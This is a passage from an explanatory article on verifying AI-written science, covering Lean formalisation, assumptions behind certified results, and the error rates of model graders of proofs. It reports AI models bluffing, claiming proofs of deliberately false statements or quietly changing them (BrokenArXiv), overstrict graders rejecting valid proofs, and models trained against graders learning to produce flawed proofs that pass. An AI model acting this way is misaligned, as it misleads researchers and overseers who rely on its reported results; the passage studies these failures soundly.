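Of the 106 claims with no coverage, 63 were outside the project's scope, and 14 were inconsistent or contradicted as written. In the partly covered claims, the missing parts typically concern randomness, running time or the number of examples an algorithm needs. All three have exact definitions, but using them in Lean often takes much more supporting theory. A certificate may therefore cover the claim that an algorithm eventually succeeds but not that it does so quickly.

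Building the library also helps with later proofs. Li and Zhang gave AI models five unpublished theorems to prove, with and without the library, in 300 runs altogether. The success rate was 48 per cent without it and 79 per cent with it.

Other sciences have much less formalised material. Li and Zhang name Statlib, Stat-Lean and StatsMLlib for statistics and machine learning, and EconCSLib for economics and computation. For chemistry, Krippendorf and colleagues cite Lean derivations in thermodynamics and chemical physics, and the LeanBET project, which verifies surface-area calculations. They also mention a library for mathematical finance and a formal language for biochemical interactions. They describe these efforts as ranging from individual demonstrations to libraries under active development, so a chemist or biologist should expect to build most of the definitions for a new argument.

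### Software is the strongest case

A computer program is already a formal object. Its text determines what it does, provided that someone has defined the programming language exactly, so a proof can be about the program itself and not just a simplified model of it. People have verified software and hardware for decades, mostly outside Lean. *Hidden Theorems*, a blog post, estimates how much formal proof exists in each system from searches of GitHub:

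| Proof assistant | Files found | Example of a verified system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rocq | 339,000 | CompCert, a compiler for the C language |
| Lean | 251,000 | |
| Isabelle and HOL Light | 183,000 | seL4, the core of an operating system |
| Agda | 75,800 | |
| ACL2 | 21,900 | The Java virtual machine |
| PVS | 4,100 | Aircraft collision avoidance |

The counts are rough, because files vary greatly in length and the Agda search included files without theorems. The post's latest examples are from 2025, so it probably leaves out most of the Lean code that AI has written since. Still, someone checking an argument about a compiler or a processor should look beyond Lean. Engineers have used ACL2, for example, to verify floating-point arithmetic in commercial processors.

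Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found in the code. In one example from Anthropic's account, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

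Every condition in that sentence matters, because a program that has several threads or receives a larger input might still crash. A program that never crashes can also give wrong answers. Proving that its answers are right requires a formal specification of what "right" means. That is easy to write for a program that sorts a list, but what counts as right for a program that recommends a treatment is mostly a medical question.

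Scientific computing can be partly formalised. People have verified in Isabelle that Monte Carlo approximation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, converges under stated assumptions. This guarantee bounds the chance of a large error but does not make any single estimate exact. The tool ∂-CROWN can certify that a neural network's output nearly satisfies a differential equation throughout a region. Krippendorf and colleagues note that this alone doesn't show that the output is close to the true solution. Showing that requires further assumptions about the equation and its starting or boundary conditions.

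### Physics without an exact definition

Douglas works around the missing definition of N=2 super Yang–Mills theory by stating what physicists assume about it as named hypotheses in Lean, H0 to H7, and proving consequences from them. One hypothesis concerns the theory's symmetry, and another its behaviour when the forces are weak. In the simplest case, the hypotheses determine how the strength of the interaction varies, up to a change in which charges count as electric and which as magnetic. The proof also takes a few classical mathematical theorems as axioms because mathlib lacks them.

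Readers have to look for unproved mathematical theorems and physical hypotheses in different places. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the unproved theorems a result relies on, but not the physical hypotheses, which are part of the result's statement. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) rules out certain symmetries in theories that unify the forces. For all its main results, the command reports only Lean's three standard axioms, but the results still depend on the physical hypotheses in their statements.

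The hypotheses were hard to state correctly. Douglas's first version treated the interaction strength as an ordinary single-valued function, and an outside reviewer noticed that this would force it to be constant, as in a theory with no interactions. A later version required a symmetry to have order exactly 2N, which would be 4 in the simplest case. But that symmetry sends a coordinate u to −u, and applying it twice gives u again, so its order is 2. The actual theory would have failed the hypothesis, so a theorem that assumed it would have been useless.

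Douglas also compared formulas with independent numerical calculations, in 278 checks at 30 to 40 digits of precision. But one proposed set of axioms passed 62 numerical checks before a language model, prompted to look for faults, found three gaps in the statements. One axiom, for instance, guaranteed that a suitable value existed at every point but not that the values formed a smooth function.

In July 2026 Douglas described the rigorous construction of Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions as a sizable piece of a Millennium Prize problem. In October OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that the pure version of the theory exists. Pure Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force without the matter they act on. The proof doesn't settle the other half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", which concerns the lightest particle in the theory, and it doesn't define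 the supersymmetric theory that Douglas studied. But it shows that an obstacle that looks permanent can disappear within months.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross and including Douglas. The committee withheld the proof while reviewing it. Lean had verified only that the proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on 3 November that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean code agreed with the informal proof.

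After reviewing the submission, Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, an omission no proof assistant would detect.

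*Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the institute where Gross works, describes the proof as one part of a larger AI result about quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force) and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee released OpenAI's remaining material on 25 November and marked it as unassessed. Even if all of it is correct, the evidence that nature follows these theories will still come from experiments.

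Most AI-written physics will not get a committee like this one. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a smaller project with a more ordinary form of review. Agents based on Claude and GPT translated statements from papers and proved them. People then reviewed the statements and definitions without rereading the proofs, and they caught formalization errors.

### A dose-response claim, taken apart

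Suppose an AI predicts that 30 mg of a new drug will lower blood pressure by 15 points on average. Its evidence is an imaginary trial in which 10 mg lowered blood pressure by 10 points and very large doses lowered it by 20. The AI assumes a common dose-response curve, in which the effect of a dose d is

E(d) = top × d / (half + d).

Here "top" is the largest possible effect and "half" is the dose that produces half of it. Since top is 20 and 10 mg gives an effect of 10, half must be 10. The effect of 30 mg is then 20 × 30 / 40 = 15. In Lean, this becomes:

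```lean
import Mathlib

theorem effect_at_30 (E : ℝ → ℝ) (top half : ℝ)
    (curve : ∀ d : ℝ, 0 ≤ d → E d = top * d / (half + d))
    (hpos : 0 < half)
    (plateau : top = 20)
    (trial : E 10 = 10) :
    E 30 = 15 := by
  have h := curve 10 (by norm_num)
  have hne : half + 10 ≠ 0 := by positivity
  rw [trial, plateau, eq_div_iff hne] at h
  have h10 : half = 10 := by linarith
  rw [curve 30 (by norm_num), plateau, h10]
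  norm_num
```

The kernel can check everything after `by`. The lines before it contain the science. `curve` is a modelling assumption, and `plateau` and `trial` are data. The argument also relies on assumptions that the code leaves out:

| Part of the argument | What it is | What could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prediction follows from the curve and the two measured effects | Deduction | The kernel |
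| The effect follows this curve | Modelling assumption | Measurements at other doses |
| The drug caused the measured falls | Causal assumption | The trial's design, especially random assignment |
| The falls averaged 10 and 20 points | Data | The trial's records |
| Future patients will respond like those in the trial | Modelling assumption | Results from other patients |

The prediction depends heavily on the choice of curve. Another common curve, E(d) = top × d² / (half² + d²), fits both measurements equally well, again with half equal to 10, but predicts an effect of 20 × 900 / 1,000 = 18 points at 30 mg. Lean would certify that prediction too. The two theorems have different hypotheses, so they don't contradict each other. Only measurements at other doses can show which curve is closer to the truth.

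The hypothesis `trial` also equates a sample average with the exact effect of the drug. A more careful version would give the effect of 10 mg as a range, for example 8 to 12 points. With the original curve and the same plateau, Lean could prove that the effect of 30 mg lies between about 13.3 and 16.4 points. Lean could also check the calculation of the 8-to-12 range from the raw data. But that calculation depends on how the researchers chose the patients, which the data file may not record correctly.

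The causal assumption is easy to miss. If doctors had given the drug mainly to patients whose blood pressure was about to fall anyway, `trial` would count that fall as an effect of the drug, and the proof would still be valid. Causal claims can be formalised in the same way, with a hypothesis that rules out such differences between patients, but the kernel cannot check whether the hypothesis is true.

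### Valid proofs from untested assumptions

Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, tested a way to divide this work between people and machines. An AI agent proposes a model and its assumptions, and proves its answer in Lean. A scientist then reviews the assumptions and conclusion, and can reject them and send the agent back. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each did four tasks, and the reviewers eventually accepted all eight proofs.

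In one task, a box held 50 black and white balls, and the first ten drawn without replacement were all black. Similar boxes are 75 per cent black on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both agents proved that the probability of the next ball being black is 313/384, or about 82 per cent.

To get this result, both agents assumed that the number of black balls follows a beta-binomial distribution. The mean and standard deviation don't imply that. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of boxes hold exactly 40 black balls, and the rest hold 27 or 28 in nearly equal proportions. With the right proportions, the mean and standard deviation are exactly the same, but the chance that the next ball is black is only about 75 per cent. Although the agents worked separately, their agreement does little to confirm the result, because it mainly reflects the same choice of distribution.

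The assumptions mattered far more in a task about a lake, where the agents had to estimate the number of fish from simulated surveys. Claude proved bounds on the average estimate under three assumptions about how easy the fish are to detect:

| Assumed detectability | Estimated number of fish |
| --- | --- |
| Higher | 2,830–2,840 |
| Central | 5,870–5,880 |
| Lower | 17,000–17,100 |

Each range is narrow because it reflects only the precision of the calculation. The real uncertainty is the sixfold difference between the rows. Someone who saw only the middle row, with a certificate attached, would think the number was known to within ten fish.

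The best reply is that these assumptions would exist without Lean too, and would be harder to find. An informal solution to the ball problem can assume a distribution without stating it, but in Lean the agent has to write it down before the proof will check. Medvedev and colleagues report that reviewers typically had to read about 30 lines of assumptions and conclusions, and never more than 97, while the full proofs ran to as many as 428 lines. Once an assumption is written down, a scientist can test it or ask how much the answer changes without it. In a task about cooling coffee, GPT gave a range of 30 to 32 minutes for one set of assumptions and 18 to 59 minutes for a wider set.

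This reply is persuasive when the deduction is long and the assumptions are few and familiar. It is weaker when the dispute is mostly about the assumptions, as with the fish, because a certificate then covers the least doubtful part of the argument. It also depends on the reviewer, who may accept "beta-binomial" in a list because it is standard, without thinking of a distribution that would give another answer. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that scientists will need to know their field well to judge assumptions proposed by a machine, and will have to read Lean or a similar language fluently.

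### Checking the experiments of AI scientists

An AI system that runs its own experiments supplies the data as well as the assumptions. To check the data, other people need to see what the system did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems, mostly ones that do machine-learning research. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of the systems, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent. The same share of systems reported a method for checking that a result was new.

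Nine of the systems used their own results to decide what to do next. Seven of them checked those results only by mechanical rerun, and the developers of another claimed a check without outside confirmation. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, had external validation inside the loop. The sample is small, and people who coded the papers separately agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about released files, so the last two findings are less certain than the one about code.

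Ding and colleagues call formal theorem proving the purest case of a reliable check, since a proof assistant, not the AI, determines what counts as a success. Laboratory experiments can provide a different sort of check, because a chemical reaction either works or doesn't, but someone still has to interpret the measurements. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned whether the compounds had been identified correctly. ChemCrow's developers had GPT-4 evaluate the chemistry agent's results and found that it could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

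## Grade by model when there is no certificate

ChemCrow's developers used GPT-4 to grade the agent's chemistry because no program could check it. Someone with a mathematical argument is in a similar position if Lean lacks the necessary definitions and nobody has time to write them. Most of the evidence on how well newer models grade comes from mathematics, where experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid. Grading is probably easier there than in chemistry or medicine, where a grader would also have to judge assumptions and data.

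### Setting up a grader

The simplest grader is a language model given a short prompt with the problem, the proof and a request for a verdict. Many graders also get a reference solution, a correct proof for comparison, and a rubric listing the points for each step. For the proof that the square of an odd number is odd, a seven-point rubric might give two points for writing n as 2k + 1, three for squaring it correctly and two for showing that the result is one more than an even number. The faulty version that leaves out the 4k would get about four points, although its conclusion is true.

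*Beyond Benchmarks* describes a more elaborate grader for AI solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a competition with six proof problems, each marked out of seven:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from several reference solutions. People then rewrote much of most rubrics, because some drafts excluded even small variations on a valid approach.
2. Gemini put every solution into the same format without changing the mathematics, so that presentation would matter less.
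3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked every solution. They could run code to check calculations.
4. If the three marks were close, the lowest one counted, since in the team's experience models mark too generously. If not, each model read all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest new mark counted.
5. People reviewed every solution and set the final mark.

The table gives the total score of three of the models that took the test, as a percentage, according to each marker.

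| Model that wrote the solutions | People | All three graders | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

The combined grader's marks were very close to the human reviewers' marks, and identical for almost every solution. GPT-5.4 did about as well by itself, while the other two graders were much too generous to the weaker sets of solutions. But the reviewers could see the graders' explanations. For the two geometry problems, where many solutions contained pages of algebra, the reviewers also assumed that the three graders had together found every error, so any error that all three missed would have counted as agreement.

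The team says it at first underestimated how much the rubrics matter. Small wording problems often misled the graders and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks. A grader of this quality therefore requires people who already understand the solution well enough to write a good rubric.

### Averages and single proofs

To test a grader, researchers usually have experts mark a set of proofs and compare the grader's marks with theirs. The results look best when they compare averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) tested ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines. ProofAutoGrader marked 14 public models' solutions to 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its average marks for the models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on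 the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones, where 1 would be a perfect increasing linear relationship.

So ProofAutoGrader is good at ranking models, but it could be even if it were often wrong about single proofs. Suppose its mark for a proof is typically off by two points out of seven, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel over 30 problems, and the typical error in a model's average is 2/√30, or less than 0.4 points. On the advanced problems, the models' averages ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points, so errors of that size would hardly affect the ranking, though the mark for a single proof would still typically be off by two points.

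Correlation also ignores constant generosity. If a grader raised every model's average by exactly one point, the correlation would be 1.

On 170 internal systems that Google DeepMind built while preparing for the Olympiad, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. One possible reason is that versions of one company's system differ less from one another than public models do, which leaves less variation for the averages to reflect. Luong and colleagues also found individual solutions where ProofAutoGrader missed a high-level logical error or marked a correct but unconventional approach too harshly. They used human marks for all their main results, and recommend using the grader alongside human verification when an individual mark has to be right.

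They also tested graders one proof at a time. In IMO-GradingBench, a model sees a problem and a solution, but no reference solution or guidelines, and puts the solution into one of four categories from correct to incorrect. The 1,000 solutions are spread roughly evenly over the categories, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best of the five models they tried, OpenAI's o3, was right 54 per cent of the time.

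### How often graders are wrong

Graders have done much better on a simpler question about competition proofs. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 experts label more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. GPT-5's verdicts matched the experts' labels 90.8 per cent of the time. When two experts labelled the same proof, they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time. If each expert is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

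(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5 per cent. GPT-5 therefore agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did. But about 84 per cent of the problems were at high-school level, and one accuracy figure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for university mathematics. Five models tried to prove 272 statements in ten subjects. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven models then marked the same proofs. A mark of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

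The experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2 per cent, which was closer to the experts than any other grader. It nevertheless failed 12.3 per cent of the proofs that the experts had passed, and passed 39.6 per cent of those that they had failed. For 1,000 proofs, that works out as follows:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 passes | 594 | 128 | 722 |
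| DeepSeek-V3 fails | 83 | 195 | 278 |
| Total | 677 | 323 | 1,000 |

DeepSeek-V3 was wrong about 211 of the 1,000, but its total was off by only 45 because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. The false acceptance rate was 38.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest of the seven models, and 74.8 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

The graders' errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 lower and DeepSeek-V3's 0.14 lower. The difference may be partly due to the proofs, because a grader can only inflate marks that ought to be low. Two of the five models that wrote the proofs passed every problem in differential equations, so graders could not inflate their marks in that subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5,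 one of those two, passed only 27.3 per cent of the combinatorics problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed 9.1 per cent.

Some of the faulty proofs relied on unstated assumptions that made the problem easier. One, in the algorithms set, assumed that an arbitrary graph was finite so that an induction would end. Another, in graph theory, assumed the result it was meant to prove and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the experts took off marks for false premises, missing assumptions and irrelevant proofs, while the model graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Such grading can reward a well-organised proof of a false statement. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16 and 0.17). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no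 such tendency.

A stricter rubric didn't improve GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues gave the model a second rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without a derivation. The correlation between its marks and the experts' was 0.69 with the ordinary rubric and 0.67 with the stricter one.

### VerifierBench

The most recent of these tests is also one of the hardest. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, assembled 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level under the name VerifierBench. Experts went through each whole proof and separated fatal errors, which destroy the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. These are the results for nine of the eleven graders, averaged over four runs:

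| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | False acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
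| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 62.1% |

("xhigh" is GPT-5.5's highest reasoning-effort setting.) Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof, but also more than three in five of the invalid ones. A "correct" verdict from it is therefore only weak evidence that a proof is valid, though an "incorrect" verdict is fairly strong evidence of an error.

These rates are worse than a grader would get on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each candidate several times and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. They dropped proofs that were trivial to judge, such as obvious nonsense.

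Most of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted had a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim. About a fifth had a structural error, such as an unfinished argument. Structural errors accounted for only 2 of the 94 failures among GPT-5.5's own proofs. A model can evidently miss a kind of error in others' proofs that it rarely makes in its own.

The newest graders in the table are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and models have improved quickly since. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly twice as many AutoformBench tasks as Opus 4.8. Better provers may also be better at catching errors. On 31 doctoral-level problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both proving and grading, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Progress in proving may therefore lower false acceptance rates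 faster than it improves graders overall.

### Without a reference solution

Someone checking an original argument usually has no reference solution, because nobody has proved the result before. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues measured how much difference a reference solution makes in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors in them, such as imprecise notation or a lemma that doesn't apply. Each error corresponded to a deduction in the marking scheme. Experts then marked the 48 altered solutions, which make up the human-written part of Trojan-Bench.

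The team measured the models' agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Two experts had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. Every model stayed below 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them.

The sample is only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little. The experts gave the same mark only 58 per cent of the time, though they were within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time. The drop from 0.70 to 0.53 still matters, because a grader's published accuracy may come from tests in which it had a correct proof to compare with.

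Running a grader repeatedly improves its accuracy only a little. Ospanov and colleagues ran each model 16 times and took the most common mark. When the model had the reference solution, this raised agreement by about 5 per cent on average compared with a single run. A more elaborate method, MABGrader, has a model write an argument for every possible mark from 0 to 7, then rates the arguments repeatedly, spending more time on the promising ones. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 with majority voting to 0.63, but hardly helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also needs a reference solution, so it can't be used to grade new results.

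Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026), in *LemmaBench*, come closer to the situation of someone with a new argument. They extract lemmas from the latest mathematics papers, add the definitions and assumptions each one needs, and ask models to prove them. Another model, or the same one, then grades the proof. In the April 2026 round, with 120 lemmas, the share of proofs accepted depended heavily on the grader:

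| Model that wrote the proofs | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by DeepSeek-R1 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 51.7% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 40.9% | 51.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own proofs the highest pass rate, possibly because of a bias towards their own work. However, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such bias in university mathematics after adjusting for proof quality and grader strictness.

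No expert marks are available for that round. For the first round, in September 2025, experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model had graded as correct. They confirmed 83 per cent of GPT-5's acceptances, 80 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's and 67 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, based on 10 to 20 proofs each. So between a sixth and a third of the accepted proofs were wrong. Peyronnet and colleagues expect newer models to do at least about as well, but the sample is too small to give a precise rate even for the older models.

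### What an accepted proof is worth

Those confirmation rates show how likely an accepted proof is to be valid, which is probably what someone with such a proof wants to know. Even an exact false acceptance rate would not be enough to determine this, because the probability also depends on what fraction of the submitted proofs are valid.

Suppose a grader accepts valid and invalid proofs at the same rates as GPT-5.5-xhigh on VerifierBench, and people submit 1,000 proofs to it. If 500 are valid, it accepts about 395 of them and about 134 of the invalid ones, so about 75 per cent of the accepted proofs are valid. If only 100 are valid, it accepts about 79 of them and about 240 of the 900 invalid ones, so only about 25 per cent of the accepted proofs are valid, even though the grader's error rates are the same.

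In general, if a share v of the proofs is valid, and the grader accepts a share a of the valid proofs and a share f of the invalid ones, the share of accepted proofs that are valid is

va / (va + (1 − v)f).

The table compares two graders from VerifierBench:

| Valid proofs among those submitted | Valid among those GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts | Valid among those Claude Opus 4.8 accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
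| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 1% | 3% | 2% |

When a grader accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is valid are multiplied by a/f, the grader's acceptance rate for valid proofs divided by its acceptance rate for invalid ones. This ratio is about 3 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. Raising the probability that a proof is valid from 10 to 90 per cent requires multiplying the odds by 81. A grader that accepts 78.9 per cent of valid proofs, as GPT-5.5-xhigh does, could do this with one acceptance only if it accepted fewer than 1 per cent of invalid proofs. A second acceptance from the same grader raises the odds by less than the first, because a model that has overlooked an error once is likely to overlook it again.

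These rates come from proofs chosen to be difficult, and a grader would easily reject many of the invalid proofs in raw AI output. But AI systems increasingly check and revise their own proofs before anyone else sees them, which removes the obvious mistakes and leaves proofs more like those in VerifierBench.

A low false acceptance rate is also not enough when few proofs are valid. In the first round of LemmaBench, GPT-5 accepted about 30 of its own proofs of roughly 240 lemmas. If 17 per cent of those 30 were wrong, it accepted about 5 invalid proofs. Unless it also rejected many valid proofs, around 200 were invalid in total, so its false acceptance rate was only 2 or 3 per cent even though about a sixth of the proofs it accepted were wrong.

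The number of valid submissions depends partly on whether the AI admits when it cannot prove something. *Beyond Benchmarks* tests this with BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements from early 2026. A model made each one by changing a true statement from a new paper's abstract into a plausible statement that contradicts it, for example by reversing an implication. People reviewed the results. The models being tested were then told to try to prove the false statements.

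A model scored full marks if it pointed out that the statement was false or that it couldn't prove it. It generally got half marks if it quietly proved a corrected statement instead, and nothing if it claimed to prove the false one or a version that still contradicted the paper. The scores were:

| Model | BrokenArXiv score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% |
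| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% |

Because some answers get half marks, these scores only set limits on how often each model was honest. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 95.5 per cent of the marks, so even if it got half marks as often as that total allows, it claimed a proof that contradicts the paper at least 91 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 claimed such a proof or quietly changed the statement in between 28 and 57 per cent of cases.

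The instruction to "try to prove" the statement pushes a model towards a proof, and the team chose it to see how often models bluff. A researcher who hopes a conjecture is true might well use the same words. If a model produces a proof of every conjecture it gets, the share of valid proofs can't be higher than the share of true conjectures, which may be small in research. A confident proof from such a model is hardly any evidence that the statement is true.

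BrokenArXiv uses a model grader, which the team found to be almost perfectly accurate. The grader only has to determine whether an answer claims to prove the statement. Any such claim is bound to be wrong, so the grader doesn't have to check any mathematics.

### When a grader rejects a sound proof

Graders also reject valid proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 in VerifierBench, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The grader often treated a customary omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. The low marks in complex analysis seem to have a similar cause. Gonzalez and colleagues report that experts often accept unstated steps in standard contour integrals, while some of the graders required every step to be written out.

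Peyronnet and colleagues give an example from LemmaBench in which GPT-5 correctly proved a lemma about two spaces on which the same group acts. The proof takes a neighbourhood V of a point y. In terms of ordinary distance, V contains every point within some distance δ of y. The proof also states that any two points of V are within δ of each other, which is wrong because two points on opposite sides of y can be almost 2δ apart. But the proof never uses this claim, so deleting it would leave the argument intact.

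Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the proof. GPT-5, acting as grader, agreed that the main argument was correct and that the remark was "not used later", but marked the step as incorrect. It was instructed to judge the proof step by step and fail the whole proof if any step failed, so it rejected the proof.

Such rejections are most likely in fields that rely on unwritten conventions, as some of the Annals papers did. An expert reader supplies the usual meaning, but a model grader may report a gap or choose a meaning that makes the theorem false.

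If most submissions are valid, a grader can reject more valid proofs than invalid ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proofs are valid and the grader again has GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates. It rejects about 190 valid proofs and 73 invalid ones, so 72 per cent of the rejected proofs are valid. Discarding every rejected proof would lose about a fifth of the valid ones.

A false rejection first affects the author, who has to write out steps that specialists would consider obvious. This is easy for an AI, though the longer proof takes people longer to read. It is harder for a person, and worse for someone with an unusual method, which ProofAutoGrader sometimes penalised even when it worked. If the author gives up, everyone who could have used the result loses too. A false acceptance mainly harms people who later build on the proof. Whoever sets up the grader decides how strict it is, and may not be harmed by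 either error.

How strict a grader should be therefore depends on what happens to the proofs it accepts. If an expert will read them all, a lenient grader wastes some of the expert's time but loses few good proofs. If other work will build directly on them, strictness is usually worth the lost proofs. Some developers make a grader stricter by accepting a proof only when several runs all accept it. A grader that rewards a model during training needs particular care, because the model can learn to produce flawed proofs that the grader accepts.

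A rejection is more useful if the grader has to say where the error is and why it matters. A mathematician who reads GPT-5's objection to the neighbourhood V can see within a minute that the proof doesn't use the remark. An objection can also be mistaken when the proof really is invalid. When Kong and colleagues rescored their graders, giving full credit only if the explanation matched the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5-xhigh's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 per cent. An author could fix everything the grader objected to and still have an invalid proof.

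## Expect the grader to be exploited when models are trained on it

Developers also use model graders to pick the best of many attempts and to reward a model during training. In both cases, the grader's published error rates become too optimistic. Kong and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 26.7 per cent for GPT-5.5-xhigh on a fixed set of proofs that had not been selected using its grades or written by a model trained on them. If a developer keeps only the proofs that a grader rates highly, or trains a model to write more of them, the remaining invalid proofs are increasingly ones that the grader misses.

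### Choosing among many attempts

Suppose a model makes eight invalid attempts at a proof, and the grader passes each one with a probability of 26.7 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects all eight is 0.733⁸, or about 8 per cent, so at least one passes about 92 per cent of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model often repeats the same mistake and some problems tend to produce mistakes that are hard to spot. Suppose the grader passes 60 per cent of invalid attempts on a third of the problems and 10 per cent on the rest. The average is still 26.7 per cent, but the chance that at least one of eight invalid attempts passes falls to 71 per cent. If all eight had the same flaw and the grader always gave that flaw the same verdict, the chance would be only 26.7 per cent.

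Correlation between checks of the same proof does more harm. Eight independent checks would all pass an invalid proof about once in 39,000 cases, but if every check overlooks the same flaw, the last seven add nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, were accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

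A majority vote can pass more invalid proofs than a single judge would. Suppose a third of invalid proofs each convince 80 per cent of judges and the rest convince none. A single judge then passes 26.7 per cent of invalid proofs, but a large panel voting by majority passes the whole third. The vote may still be worthwhile if it also accepts enough valid proofs that a single judge would reject. Iyengar shows that, with many attempts, a majority vote makes the chosen answer less reliable exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

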